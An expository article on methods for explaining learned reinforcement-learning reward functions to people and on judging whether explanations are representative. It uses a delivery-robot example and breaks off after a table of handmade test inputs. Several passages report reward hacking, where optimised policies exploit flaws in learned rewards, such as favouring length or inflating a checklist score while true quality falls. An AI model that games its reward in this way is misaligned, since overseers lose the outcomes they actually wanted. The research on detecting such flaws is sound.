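# Explaining reinforcement-learning reward functions to people: methods, user studies and whether the explanations are representative

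## Reward functions and the main ways of explaining them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The score comes from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to a state, an action or a stretch of behaviour. The rule for chess is short, but designers struggle to write one that captures what people want from driving a car or wiping down a table, so researchers often fit the function to human data instead. A learned reward function is often a neural network, and people can't tell what it rewards by reading it. Reward explanations are meant to show them. The main difficulty in judging these methods is that an explanation can be correct about every case it shows and still leave the reader with a wrong idea of how the function scores everything else.

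### States, actions and returns

Most of the literature describes the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′. How likely each next state is depends only on s and a, and these probabilities make up the dynamics of the environment. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the step a number. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it:

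G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Suppose the owners of a delivery robot in an office building want it to earn 10 points for a delivery, lose 1 point per minute, and lose 4 points each time it crosses a wet floor, where it might slip. There is no discounting. The robot instead has a learned reward function that has the same first two terms but gives the wet floor a weight of 0.

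| Route | Minutes | Wet crossings | Intended reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 | 0 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Wet | 4 | 1 | 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

The robot takes the dry route under the intended reward but drives across the wet floor under the learned one. In a building where the floors are always dry, the third term never applies. The two functions give every trajectory there the same score, so watching the robot there would not reveal the difference between them.

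### Learning a reward from people

One common way to learn a reward function is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from demonstrations. A person performs the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour a sensible choice. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* sets out the problem for an optimal demonstrator and characterises the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always has more than one member, and it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under that reward.

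In their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) call the problem ill-posed for this reason and describe the usual remedy, which is to assume something about how the demonstrator behaves. In the maximum-entropy version, the probability that an expert produces a trajectory τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. The algorithm then picks the reward function that makes the observed demonstrations most likely. If an operator steers the delivery robot the long way round a wet patch, the algorithm lowers the wet-floor weight. Demonstrations in a dry building provide no evidence about that weight, whichever assumption is used.

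People cannot demonstrate everything they can judge. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the case of a robot with many joints and a very non-human body, and learn from comparisons instead. Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximise the reward that the current estimate predicts.
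2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the resulting trajectories, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that they cannot compare them.
3. The system refits the reward estimate to all the comparisons so far, leaving out the pairs marked as incomparable.

The fit rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring clip 1 is

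P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. Applied to the two delivery routes, the intended reward (4 against 2) implies that a person picks the dry route about 88% of the time. The learned reward (4 against 6) implies about 12%. Given enough such comparisons, the fit would correct the wet-floor weight.

Labellers can only judge the behaviour they are shown. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes preference learning as a loop of four phases, starting with collecting trajectories from the current policy, which is random at first. Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. People therefore rated less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the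 learned reward function extrapolates to the rest.

### Why inspect a reward before training on it

The usual way to check a learned reward is to train a policy on it and watch how the policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that a policy may behave badly because the training algorithm failed to optimise a sound reward, or behave well even though the reward is wrong. For example, suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent looks reliable as long as it can reach A, but once A becomes unreachable it goes to C, the user's last choice.

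Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, note that training a policy in a complex environment can also take a great deal of computation, which makes it hard to compare several candidate rewards quickly. People often learn a reward so that they can reuse it in environments with different dynamics, and training a new policy for each one is rarely feasible, even when they can list the environments.

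Inspecting a learned reward function can reveal that it depends on an irrelevant feature. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) adapts an example in which a dashboard indicator lights up whenever a human driver brakes. The agent learns to assign positive reward to braking while the indicator is on. The light accompanies good braking throughout the data but has nothing to do with why the human brakes, so a policy trained on this reward would probably be unsafe. A person who could see that the reward depends on the light would catch the mistake before a policy was trained on it.

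### Different rewards, same behaviour

Inspection has a complication that does not arise with, say, an image classifier. Two reward functions can look quite unlike each other and still make exactly the same policies optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the changes that are always harmless. They amount to

R′(s, a, s′) = cR(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with c > 0.

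The constant c rescales every reward. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and at each step the agent also receives the discounted change in that number, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Researchers call this added term potential-based shaping. When the discounted shaping terms are summed over a trajectory of T steps, each γΦ(s′) cancels against the −Φ(s) of the next step, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In an endless discounted task with a bounded potential, the first term goes to zero. Jenner and Gleave note that in a task that ends, the potential of the final states has to be zero. In both cases the new return is c times the old return, minus Φ(s₀). Because the agent can't influence where it starts, the ranking of policies stays the same.

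For the delivery robot, let Φ be minus the number of minutes to the door by the quickest way. It is −4 at the start and 0 at the door. Each minute of progress along the quickest way now earns +1, which cancels the time penalty. The intended reward now gives the dry route 8 instead of 4 and the wet route 6 instead of 2, so the dry route still scores 2 points more. But someone who looked at the individual steps of the wet route would see zeros for the minutes, and might well conclude that there is no penalty for time. Jenner and Gleave address this problem by searching for a simpler equivalent reward to show people.

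Gleave and colleagues show that, in an endless discounted task, a suitable shift in Φ absorbs a constant added to every step. But the delivery robot's task ends at the door, so longer routes collect the constant more often. If the robot loses a further 2 points per minute, the dry route falls to −8 and the wet route to −6, and the wet route becomes the better one. It therefore makes sense that *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines shaping, positive scaling and constant shifts separately.

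Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward may lead to a worse policy unless one assumes something more about the environment. Within one fixed environment there is more room, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of it each kind of human data leaves open, assuming unlimited data and a person who behaves exactly as the algorithm supposes. Three of their results bear on explanations:

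- Trajectories from an expert who chooses better actions with higher probability, but makes errors, fix the reward up to shaping, arbitrary changes on steps that nobody can reach, and a redistribution of reward among the possible outcomes of an action that keeps its average the same.
- Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories fix it up to shaping with a potential that is equal across all starting states, and arbitrary changes on unreachable steps.
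- Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones. A person who errs more often on close calls gives away how large the differences are, while one who never errs reveals only the order.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for demonstrations to a more general class of state and action spaces. With the environment fixed, demonstrations still cannot distinguish between rewards that differ only by shaping and by changes in states the expert never visits, such as the wet floor in a dry building.

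Redistributing reward among outcomes matters when the environment changes. Suppose that the robot slips on half its wet crossings. A reward that takes off 4 points for every crossing and a reward that takes off 8 points only for a slip then have the same average, and they rank all policies identically. In a building with better flooring, where the robot slips one time in ten, the first reward still gives the wet route 2 points, but the second gives it 10 − 4 − 0.8 = 5.2, which is more than the dry route's 4. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data do not rule out such redistributions, the learned reward can take practically any average value wherever the dynamics differ between the two environments. This result requires the reward to vary with the next state, so it does not hold for rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

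This affects how to mark a reader's answers. A reader who believes that the robot gets 20 for a delivery and loses 2 per minute and 8 per wet crossing has the intended reward right in every respect that affects behaviour.

### Explaining a reward and explaining a policy

An explanation of a policy tells people what the agent does or why it did something. An explanation of a reward tells them what training encouraged the agent to do, which can differ from what the agent does when training falls short. Most work in explainable reinforcement learning concerns the agent's behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the agent's policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. It has no separate category for explaining the reward function, although some of the methods use the reward function to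 explain an action. Yu and colleagues, in their survey of rewards, list interpreting reward models as a direction for future work.

Michaud and colleagues argue that reward functions may be easier to understand than policies. They borrow an illustration from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but knows where the car will end up. They expect the difference in difficulty to grow if agents become more capable while human objectives grow more complicated only slowly, but they have not measured this, and they doubt that human objectives are simple. They also concede that policies still need explaining, because imperfect optimisation introduces faults that cannot be found by inspecting the reward.

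The other common division is by scope. *TREX* (2026) summarises the explainability literature as distinguishing local techniques, which explain specific decisions, from global ones, which explain overall patterns of behaviour. The distinction also applies to rewards. Russell and Santos, whose earlier work Michaud and colleagues cite, separated the features that matter to the predicted reward in one state from those that matter across all states. For the delivery robot's learned reward, "This trip scored 6, from 10 for the delivery and minus 4 for the time" is a local explanation, while "Wet floors never affect the score" is a global one and a much stronger claim. Many local explanations can support a global one only if they cover the relevant variety of cases. A hundred trips through a dry building would not show whether wet floors affect the score.

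### Feature-space and policy-space explanations

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) divides reward explanations into two categories by the form of the information. Feature-space explanations list the features the reward depends on and their weights. A feature is a property of the situation, such as minutes elapsed. Policy-space explanations show behaviour, and the reader infers the reward from it. Each category has three kinds of explanation, which the table applies to the robot's learned reward.

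| Category | Kind | What the reader gets | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature space | Direct reward function | All features and their weights | Delivery +10, minute −1, wet crossing 0 |
| Feature space | Feature subset | Some of the features, with weights | Delivery +10, minute −1 |
| Feature space | Reward abstraction | Features merged into broader concepts, with weights | Promptness counts, floor safety does not |
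| Policy space | Trajectory demonstration | One or more runs, for instance the best or the worst | A clip of the four-minute wet route |
| Policy space | Policy summary | Behaviour in a few selected states | The turn taken where the two routes divide |
| Policy space | Factored policy | The value of each action, split by reward component | Wet turn: 10, −4, 0. Dry turn: 10, −6, 0 |

A policy summary usually shows the important states. Under one definition that Sanneman and Shah adopt, a state's importance is the gap in expected return between its best and worst actions. The factored policy is close to the border between the categories because it shows numbers for each component alongside the behaviour.

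Neither category suits every reward. Sanneman and Shah expect feature-space explanations to work best when a limited number of interpretable features can represent the reward. A long list of weights is hard to keep in mind, and even a reader who understands every weight may not be able to predict what the robot will do. Policy-space explanations may work better when people can't interpret the features, as is often the case with neural networks. Sanneman and Shah's paper covers only linear rewards, in which each feature contributes its weight times its value. A single weight for wet floors could not represent a 4-point penalty that applies only when the robot is carrying hot coffee. Sanneman and Shah also proposed tests of human understanding and an experiment, and the later *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* reports a comparison of this kind.

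### The robot's reward explained in both ways

A feature-space explanation of the learned reward could be a single line: "Delivery: +10. Each minute: −1. Each wet-floor crossing: 0." An owner who cares about slipping will notice the zero. The line also applies to every building the robot may work in, provided that the reward function is linear in these three features. Showing only a subset of the features can hide the fault. An owner who sees only the first two weights cannot tell whether the wet floor has no weight or was left out to save space. If the owner knows that these are the two largest weights, they can infer that a wet-floor crossing counts for no more than a minute does.

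A policy-space explanation could be a clip in which the robot reaches the fork and takes the four-minute wet route. This also exposes the fault, but less precisely. If w is the penalty per wet crossing, the robot's choice implies that 10 − 4 − w is at least 10 − 6, so w is at most 2. A penalty of 1.5 would produce the same clip, and so would a bonus for getting wet. A second clip, in which the robot picks the wet route over a dry one that takes four and a half minutes, lowers the limit on w to 0.5. The reader has to do this arithmetic, or something like it, without being told the time penalty.

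Clips recorded in a building with dry floors contain no information about w, because the robot always takes the shortest route, as it would under the intended reward. An owner who has watched them could correctly predict the score of any further trip through that building, but would have no basis for predicting how the function scores a wet corridor elsewhere. The clips are therefore accurate but not representative as an explanation of the reward function.

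## What it means for an explanation to be representative

"Representative" can refer to at least three properties of an explanation, and an explanation can have one without the others. Clips from the dry building, for example, can be representative in the sense that they are a fair sample of the delivery robot's trips there.

### Three properties with one name

Statisticians noticed the ambiguity long ago. Kruskal and Mosteller catalogued the uses of "representative sample" in a series of papers from 1979 and 1980, and Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, boil the catalogue down to concepts that researchers can measure. One is reflection: the sample has the same proportions as the population. Another is coverage: the sample contains the population's variety, with at least one item from each relevant part, in whatever proportions.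 Explanations add a third possibility, because their purpose is to enable someone to predict something. For a reward explanation the properties are:

- The examples shown are a fair sample of the inputs.
- The explanation addresses every part of the input range.
- A reader who has studied the explanation predicts the reward accurately across the test distribution.

An owner deciding whether to train a robot on the reward needs the third property. The other two matter to the owner only as much as they help produce it.

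A fair sample and a sample with good coverage can be quite different. Suppose 5% of trips offer a wet short cut. A fair set of 100 clips then has 95 dry trips and 5 with the short cut, while a set with 50 of each covers both kinds more evenly. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measure coverage of such categories by the Shannon entropy, −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the sample in category i. The fair set scores 0.20 and the even set 0.69, the maximum for two categories. But anyone who used the even set to estimate how often trips offer a wet short cut would get 50%, ten times the true figure. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note that strict coverage will usually distort averages.

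A sample is also representative only in relation to a particular population, as *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) argues, and no sampling technique guarantees that it will be. A random sample can differ noticeably from the population, and a hand-picked one can match it on the dimension that matters. Authors often don't state the population. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found that 10 of 108 papers introducing new datasets at one conference track in 2021 claimed representativeness without justification.

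### Definitions of coverage

Researchers in explainable AI use "coverage" for several different quantities. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, calls two earlier surveys' definitions vague. It also notes that researchers use "fidelity", "faithfulness" and "truthfulness" interchangeably for the match between an explanation and the model.

Three works define coverage more specifically. Ribeiro (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, defines it as how often people think they can predict the model, and precision as how accurate those predictions are. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) defines the coverage of an if-then rule as the share of inputs that meet its conditions, and its precision as the share of those inputs for which it gives the model's output. In *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), coverage is the radius of a sphere around the explained case.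 The table applies each definition to the rule "If the route is dry, the score is 10 minus the minutes", in the building where 5% of trips offer a wet short cut that the robot takes.

| Source | Coverage is | For the dry-route rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard | The variety in the examples | None, if all the clips behind the rule are dry |
| Ribeiro | How often people think they can predict | 95% or 100%, depending on the reader |
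| *Beyond Attribution* | The share of inputs that meet the conditions | 95% of trips |
| *Understanding surrogate explanations* | A radius around one case | A distance, which does not translate into a share of trips |

Even the third row needs careful reading, because *Beyond Attribution* computes the share over altered copies of the input being explained. A coverage of 95% does not necessarily mean 95% of the inputs the model receives in use.

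Ribeiro's two measures, coverage and precision, distinguish a gap in someone's knowledge from a false belief. After watching only dry clips, a cautious owner predicts scores for dry trips and admits not knowing about the rest, which gives 95% coverage and 100% precision. A careless owner assumes that the learned reward contains the intended 4-point penalty, and so has 100% coverage and 95% precision. In a building where 60% of trips offer a wet short cut, the cautious owner's coverage falls to 40%, and so does the careless owner's precision. Both owners are right about the same trips, but only the careless one would go on to train the robot. Ribeiro warns that explanations that are accurate near one input can lead to this mistake, because people can't easily tell how far "near" extends. His method produces rules whose conditions state where they apply.

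### The reader's error, on average and at worst

Let R(x) be the true output of the reward function for input x, R̂(x) the reader's estimate after seeing the explanation, and D the test distribution. The third property then amounts to a small value of

average error = E over x drawn from D of ℓ(R̂(x), R(x)),

where ℓ is some measure of how wrong a single estimate is. It could be the difference in points, or simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Since a reader who doubles every weight still has everything right that affects behaviour, an evaluator has to put the estimates on the reward's scale first, or else ask questions that do not depend on scale, such as which of two routes scores higher.

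The loss also has to penalize vague guesses, because an owner who guesses that every trip scores between −100 and 10 will never be wrong. *ExSum* (2022) studies the general rules that people draw from many local explanations, and it measures sharpness as well as validity for this reason. In one of its examples, a loosely stated rule is valid 90.4% of the time but has a sharpness of only 28.6%. Asking readers for a single number rather than a range avoids the problem.

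An average can hide a large error in a small region. The alternative is to divide the inputs into regions and report the worst one:

worst-region error = the largest value, over all regions g, of E[ℓ(R̂(x), R(x)) given that x is in g].

The careless owner expects the wet route to score 2, but it scores 6 under the learned reward. The owner's prediction is therefore off by 4 points on each trip with a wet short cut and by zero on all others. The average error is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points in the first building and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points in the second. The worst-region error is 4 points in both.

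Someone has to choose the regions, though. If every input is its own region, the reader must be right about every input, and if wet and dry trips share a region, the 4-point error disappears into the average again. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) takes the regions from the explanations themselves and defines the fidelity of a set of local explanations as that of its least accurate member. This figure leaves out inputs that no explanation in the set applies to, so it needs to be reported with the share of inputs covered.

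Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, replace the regions with a set of changes to the data. They start from a model with two perfectly correlated input features. The model uses only the second feature, and the explanation mentions only the first. On the available data the explanation predicts the model's output every time, but it fails as soon as the two features vary independently. Their remedy is to choose the explanation E that minimises

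the largest value, over shifts δ in Δ, of E over x drawn from p_δ of ℓ(E(x), B(x)),

where B is the model, p_δ is the original distribution moved by δ, and Δ contains shifts that change a few features by a limited amount. In practice they minimise an upper bound, which moves each input separately in the worst direction. If that bound is at most ε, then the explanation is also right, to within 2ε on average, about what happens when any single feature changes by a permitted amount.

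Turning a dry floor wet is a change of this kind, so for the delivery robot such an explanation would have to get the wet-floor weight right even if every recorded trip was dry. This is possible because anyone with the learned reward function can compute its score for an unrecorded trip. In tests on health, criminal-justice and education data, Lakkaraju and colleagues built explanations from one subgroup and checked them on another. Their explanations lost substantially less accuracy on the second subgroup than those from three established methods, and were at least as accurate on the first. The tests compared explanations with models, so they do not show what a person would have understood.

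An explanation can be inaccurate in the very region it directs the reader to. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) compares fidelity, the average accuracy over a neighbourhood of the input, with relevance, the accuracy on the part of that neighbourhood selected by the explanation's own features. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around one input, had the best fidelity but not the best relevance. For explanations built under a constraint that LIME lacks, a small average error was in practice a reliable sign of a small error in the selected part. Average accuracy can therefore be evidence of accuracy in a particular region, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the explanation was made.

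### How many random examples it takes

Random sampling often misses rare behaviour, even though it is the obvious way to get a fair set of examples. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of the inputs, each random example misses it with probability 1 − p, and k independent examples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. For the wet short cuts, p = 0.05, so ten clips all miss them with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

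| Share of inputs | Chance that 10 examples miss it | Examples needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0001 | 4 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 14 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 59 |
| 2% | 0.82 | 149 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 299 |

If a behaviour appears in a small fraction p of clips, a person needs to see roughly 3/p clips to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That means 59 clips when p is 5% and 299 when p is 1%, and few people will watch that many. The formula also assumes that viewers notice the behaviour when it appears and that the clips are drawn independently. If all the clips come from one dry week, the owner learns about as much about behaviour on wet floors from ten clips as from one.

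Rare faults are harder still to find when there are several. Suppose a reward has five separate faults, each affecting 1% of inputs. Together they affect as many inputs as the wet short cuts do, but a set of 59 random examples will miss an average of 2.8 of them.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, run into the same difficulty in checking explanations of classifiers. One of their two criteria, consistency, requires that inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. If "contains a zebra" explains why a model labels one photograph "savannah", it should not also explain why the model labels another "rainforest". They measure consistency as a probability, and show that it equals the accuracy of an idealised reader who sees only the explanation and guesses each label in proportion to how often it comes with that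 explanation. Estimating consistency from a sample requires seeing each explanation at least twice. The sample provides no information about explanations that never appear in it, the "missing mass", and these could be arbitrarily bad.

Dasgupta and colleagues estimated consistency for decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true value was 1. For a tree with 64 leaves, a few records were enough for a good estimate. With 2,048 leaves, it took 4,300 records for the estimate to reach even 0.9. This method cannot check an explanation that is different for every input. A reward explanation that gives one clip and one score per trip has nearly the same problem, unless the reader can group the trips into kinds.

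### Which inputs to average over

None of these quantities has a value until someone fixes the test distribution. There are at least four reasonable candidates for a learned reward.

| Test distribution | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Trajectories of the current policy | Trips under an older navigation program that avoids wet floors |
| The reward's training data | Demonstrations from the dry building |
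| Deployment inputs | Trips in a new building where 60% offer a wet short cut |
| Inputs reached after optimisation | Trips by a robot trained on the learned reward, which takes every wet short cut it finds |

The careless owner makes no mistakes on the first two. With the same beliefs, the owner is right 95% of the time on trips in the building with 5% wet short cuts, but 40% of the time in the new building. Dasgupta and colleagues give a similar example: an explanation of an animal recogniser can safely ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia. The ranking of explanation methods can also depend on whose data they are tested on. When Dasgupta and colleagues split a set of census records into two populations with different proportions of high earners, Anchors was the most consistent method in the first, with a score of 0.934, and SHAP was the most consistent in the second,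 with 0.885.

If no kind of input is more than c times as common in the new distribution as in the old one, the reader's error rate grows by at most a factor of c. Wet short cuts are 12 times as common in the new building, and the owner's error rate rises from 5% to 60%, the full factor of 12. But if a kind of input never occurs in the old distribution, as with wet floors in the dry building, there is no such limit, and good results there guarantee nothing about the error rate in the new distribution. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) addresses an easier problem by bounding the gap between the average fidelity of local explanations on the training points and their expected fidelity on unseen ones.

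An evaluator can try to sample deployment inputs in advance, but the inputs reached after optimisation depend on the reward function itself, because training steers the agent towards whatever scores well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the outputs of the optimised policy. One of its examples is a reward model that has learned to use length as a sign of quality. This may work well enough on the responses that people labelled, but it fails once training produces responses that are long and have little other merit.

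*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example of how quickly this can happen. A language model responds to a prompt with one of three outputs, which the reward model scores as follows.

| Output | Share | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

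The reward looks sensible on ordinary outputs because it ranks the two common ones correctly. An explainer who draws ten random examples would miss the third output 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), but a system that draws 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward would miss it only 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). A person who understands how the reward treats the first two outputs but is mistaken about the third is therefore right about 98% of ordinary outputs and only 13% of selected ones. Keeping the best of n draws makes any output at most n times as common, so selecting from a few draws reduces a person's accuracy by a limited amount.

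Experiments with real training show the same shift. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people preferred the summaries of a lightly optimised model, but under stronger optimisation the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions with a checklist-based score as the reward. This score and a separate "gold" measure of quality rose together for about 240 training steps. The gold measure then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between a learned reward and the true one grows predictably with the strength of the optimisation. None of this work tested readers of explanations, but a reader whose beliefs come from outputs collected before training is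 in a similar position to a reward model trained on such outputs.

Where a reward makes errors also matters. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares rewards that reverse the ranking of the best responses with rewards that reverse the ranking of the worst. Errors among the best responses did little harm while the policy stayed close to its starting point, but ruined the results as it moved away. A reward that ranked only the top 10% or so correctly did almost as well as a perfect one. An explanation for someone about to train on a reward should therefore be especially accurate about high-scoring outputs, even if these are a tiny part of any random sample.

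Common outputs are still not safe to ignore. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through a toy problem with five outputs and two faulty rewards whose largest errors are the same size. The first reward overrates two rare, poor outputs, and under flexible optimisation the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 before falling to 0.40. The second overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. A modest random sample would probably reveal the second fault but could easily miss the first.

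### Fair samples and teaching sets

There is a good argument against fair samples as explanations. A teacher does not pick exercises in proportion to how often they come up in life, and a deliberately unrepresentative set of examples may teach the whole reward function faster than a random one. For the delivery robot this is easy to show. If the owner knows that the reward is a weighted sum of deliveries, minutes and wet crossings, three trips with their scores are enough:

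1. A dry trip of six minutes scores 4.
2. A dry trip of four minutes scores 6, so a minute costs 1 point and a delivery is worth 10.
3. A trip of four minutes with one wet crossing also scores 6, so a wet crossing costs nothing.

A third of this set has a wet crossing, compared with 5% of ordinary trips, yet the owner can now predict the score of every trip in every building. Ten random clips would have had a 60% chance of including no wet crossings. A fair sample is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate predictions.

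The teaching set works because the owner knows the form of the reward. If the reward also included a penalty for carrying hot coffee across a wet floor, the same three trips would fit it just as well, and the owner wouldn't learn about the penalty. Whoever picks the examples has to know, or guess, which distinctions matter. Random examples don't require this knowledge. A random sample of 59 has a more than 95% chance of including any given behaviour that makes up at least 5% of cases, even if nobody suspected that the behaviour existed.

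The experimental evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) tested ways of choosing clips on people recruited online, although the clips explained an agent's policy and not its reward. Each participant watched ten clips of the agent moving through a simple world of four rooms. The first group saw random clips, and the second saw clips containing the states where the agent was surest of its action. All of these clips started in the same room. The third group's clips started from positions spread evenly across the area the agent could reach. The test questions then placed the agent in a different room, where it usually failed, and asked which of three continuations was the agent's.

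With ten people per group, the first group chose correctly 4% of the time, the second 15% and the third 36%. Guessing would have given 33%. The third group did significantly better than the others, but Frost and colleagues call its result only marginally above chance. On a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed from starting points in all four rooms, the groups scored 63%, 64% and 69%, with no significant difference. The clips of supposedly decisive moments probably helped so little on the first task because they came from the same room as the random clips, so they could not show what the agent did elsewhere. The scores far below chance also suggest that people did not treat the unseen rooms as unknown. Frost and colleagues thought that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere.

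Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, come closer to testing the argument on a reward. They explained a learned reward with pairs of trajectories that start in the same state and then diverge, and trained a neural network, in place of a human reader, to predict the rewards. Networks trained on pairs chosen for qualities such as a large difference in reward predicted unseen pairs better than networks trained on random pairs. This supports selecting pairs for such qualities, but the "random" pairs contrasted the agent's behaviour with uniformly random actions, so they were not a representative sample of what the agent does. The test pairs also came from the same generators as the explanations, so the result does not show how well the networks would predict the reward on ordinary trajectories.

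A teaching set also gives people a false idea of how often things happen. An owner who sees a wet crossing in every third trip may overestimate how much the fault matters in a mostly dry building. Survey researchers routinely correct for this kind of distortion by weighting the answers. For example, a study of suicide attempts cited by Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard deliberately included extra young, Black and Hispanic adults, then weighted the answers to match the US population. An explainer can do something similar by showing as many wet trips as the owner needs to see and stating that they make up 5% of all trips.

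The argument for teaching sets applies to the examples but not to the test questions. If the questions come from the teaching set's distribution, the score doesn't estimate accuracy on the inputs the owner cares about. Random questions from the distribution of those inputs do give such an estimate, but a short test can easily miss the same rare cases that the examples missed. There is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that neither ten random clips nor ten random questions contain a wet short cut, in which case the careless owner gets full marks.

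A test can catch a particular misconception only if it includes questions that someone with the misconception would answer differently from someone without it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. On that text, a unit that responds to "doctor" looks the same as one that responds to "male". Only a sentence about a female doctor, or a man with another job, can distinguish them. A test of the robot's owner would likewise need to deliberately include some wet trips. The results for those trips should be reported separately from the results for the random questions, because a combined average would reflect a mix of trips that no building has.

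## Examples chosen by the authors as evidence

In much of the early work on explaining learned rewards, researchers trained a reward function, applied their method to it and interpreted the resulting pictures themselves, without outside readers. Such pictures are illustrative examples, meaning cases the researchers selected to show that their method works. One good example proves that a method can expose a real fault, but it doesn't show how often the method does so or whether someone who didn't already know the right answer would have noticed the fault.

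### Saliency and occlusion maps

Michaud and colleagues, who gave the example of the brake indicator, looked for such faults with two types of heat map. Gradient saliency applies to a single step of behaviour. It uses the derivative of the reward with respect to each input, ∂R/∂(s, a, s′), to show how quickly the reward would change if a given pixel changed slightly. An occlusion map shows the effect of larger changes. The researcher blurs each region of the image in turn and records how much the predicted reward changes.

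Gradients can miss important inputs because they measure only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the delivery robot has a moisture sensor that reads from 0 to 1, and its reward drops by 4 points whenever the reading is above 0.5. At a reading of 0.1, the gradient is zero, even though a wet floor would lower the reward by 4 points. Michaud and colleagues used gradients for small gridworlds, where single pixels matter, and occlusion for Atari video games, where the relevant objects are blocks of pixels. Other techniques they tried, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, performed poorly in their setting.

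The researchers gave the reward networks favourable conditions by training them directly on the true reward for steps taken by an expert policy, rather than on human data that might be noisy or biased. In the main gridworld, a goal block appears in one of two corners of an 11 × 11 image, and the agent earns 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. The environment's code checks where the goal was before the step and whether the agent is there afterwards. But the maps for six steps showed that the network responded mainly to the image after the step. The researchers guessed that it had learned a simpler rule, outputting 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if not. This rule works in this gridworld because the block disappears only when the agent covers it.

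To check the guess, they built three counterfactual inputs by hand.

| Handmade input | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent on one of them | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | Strongly negative |

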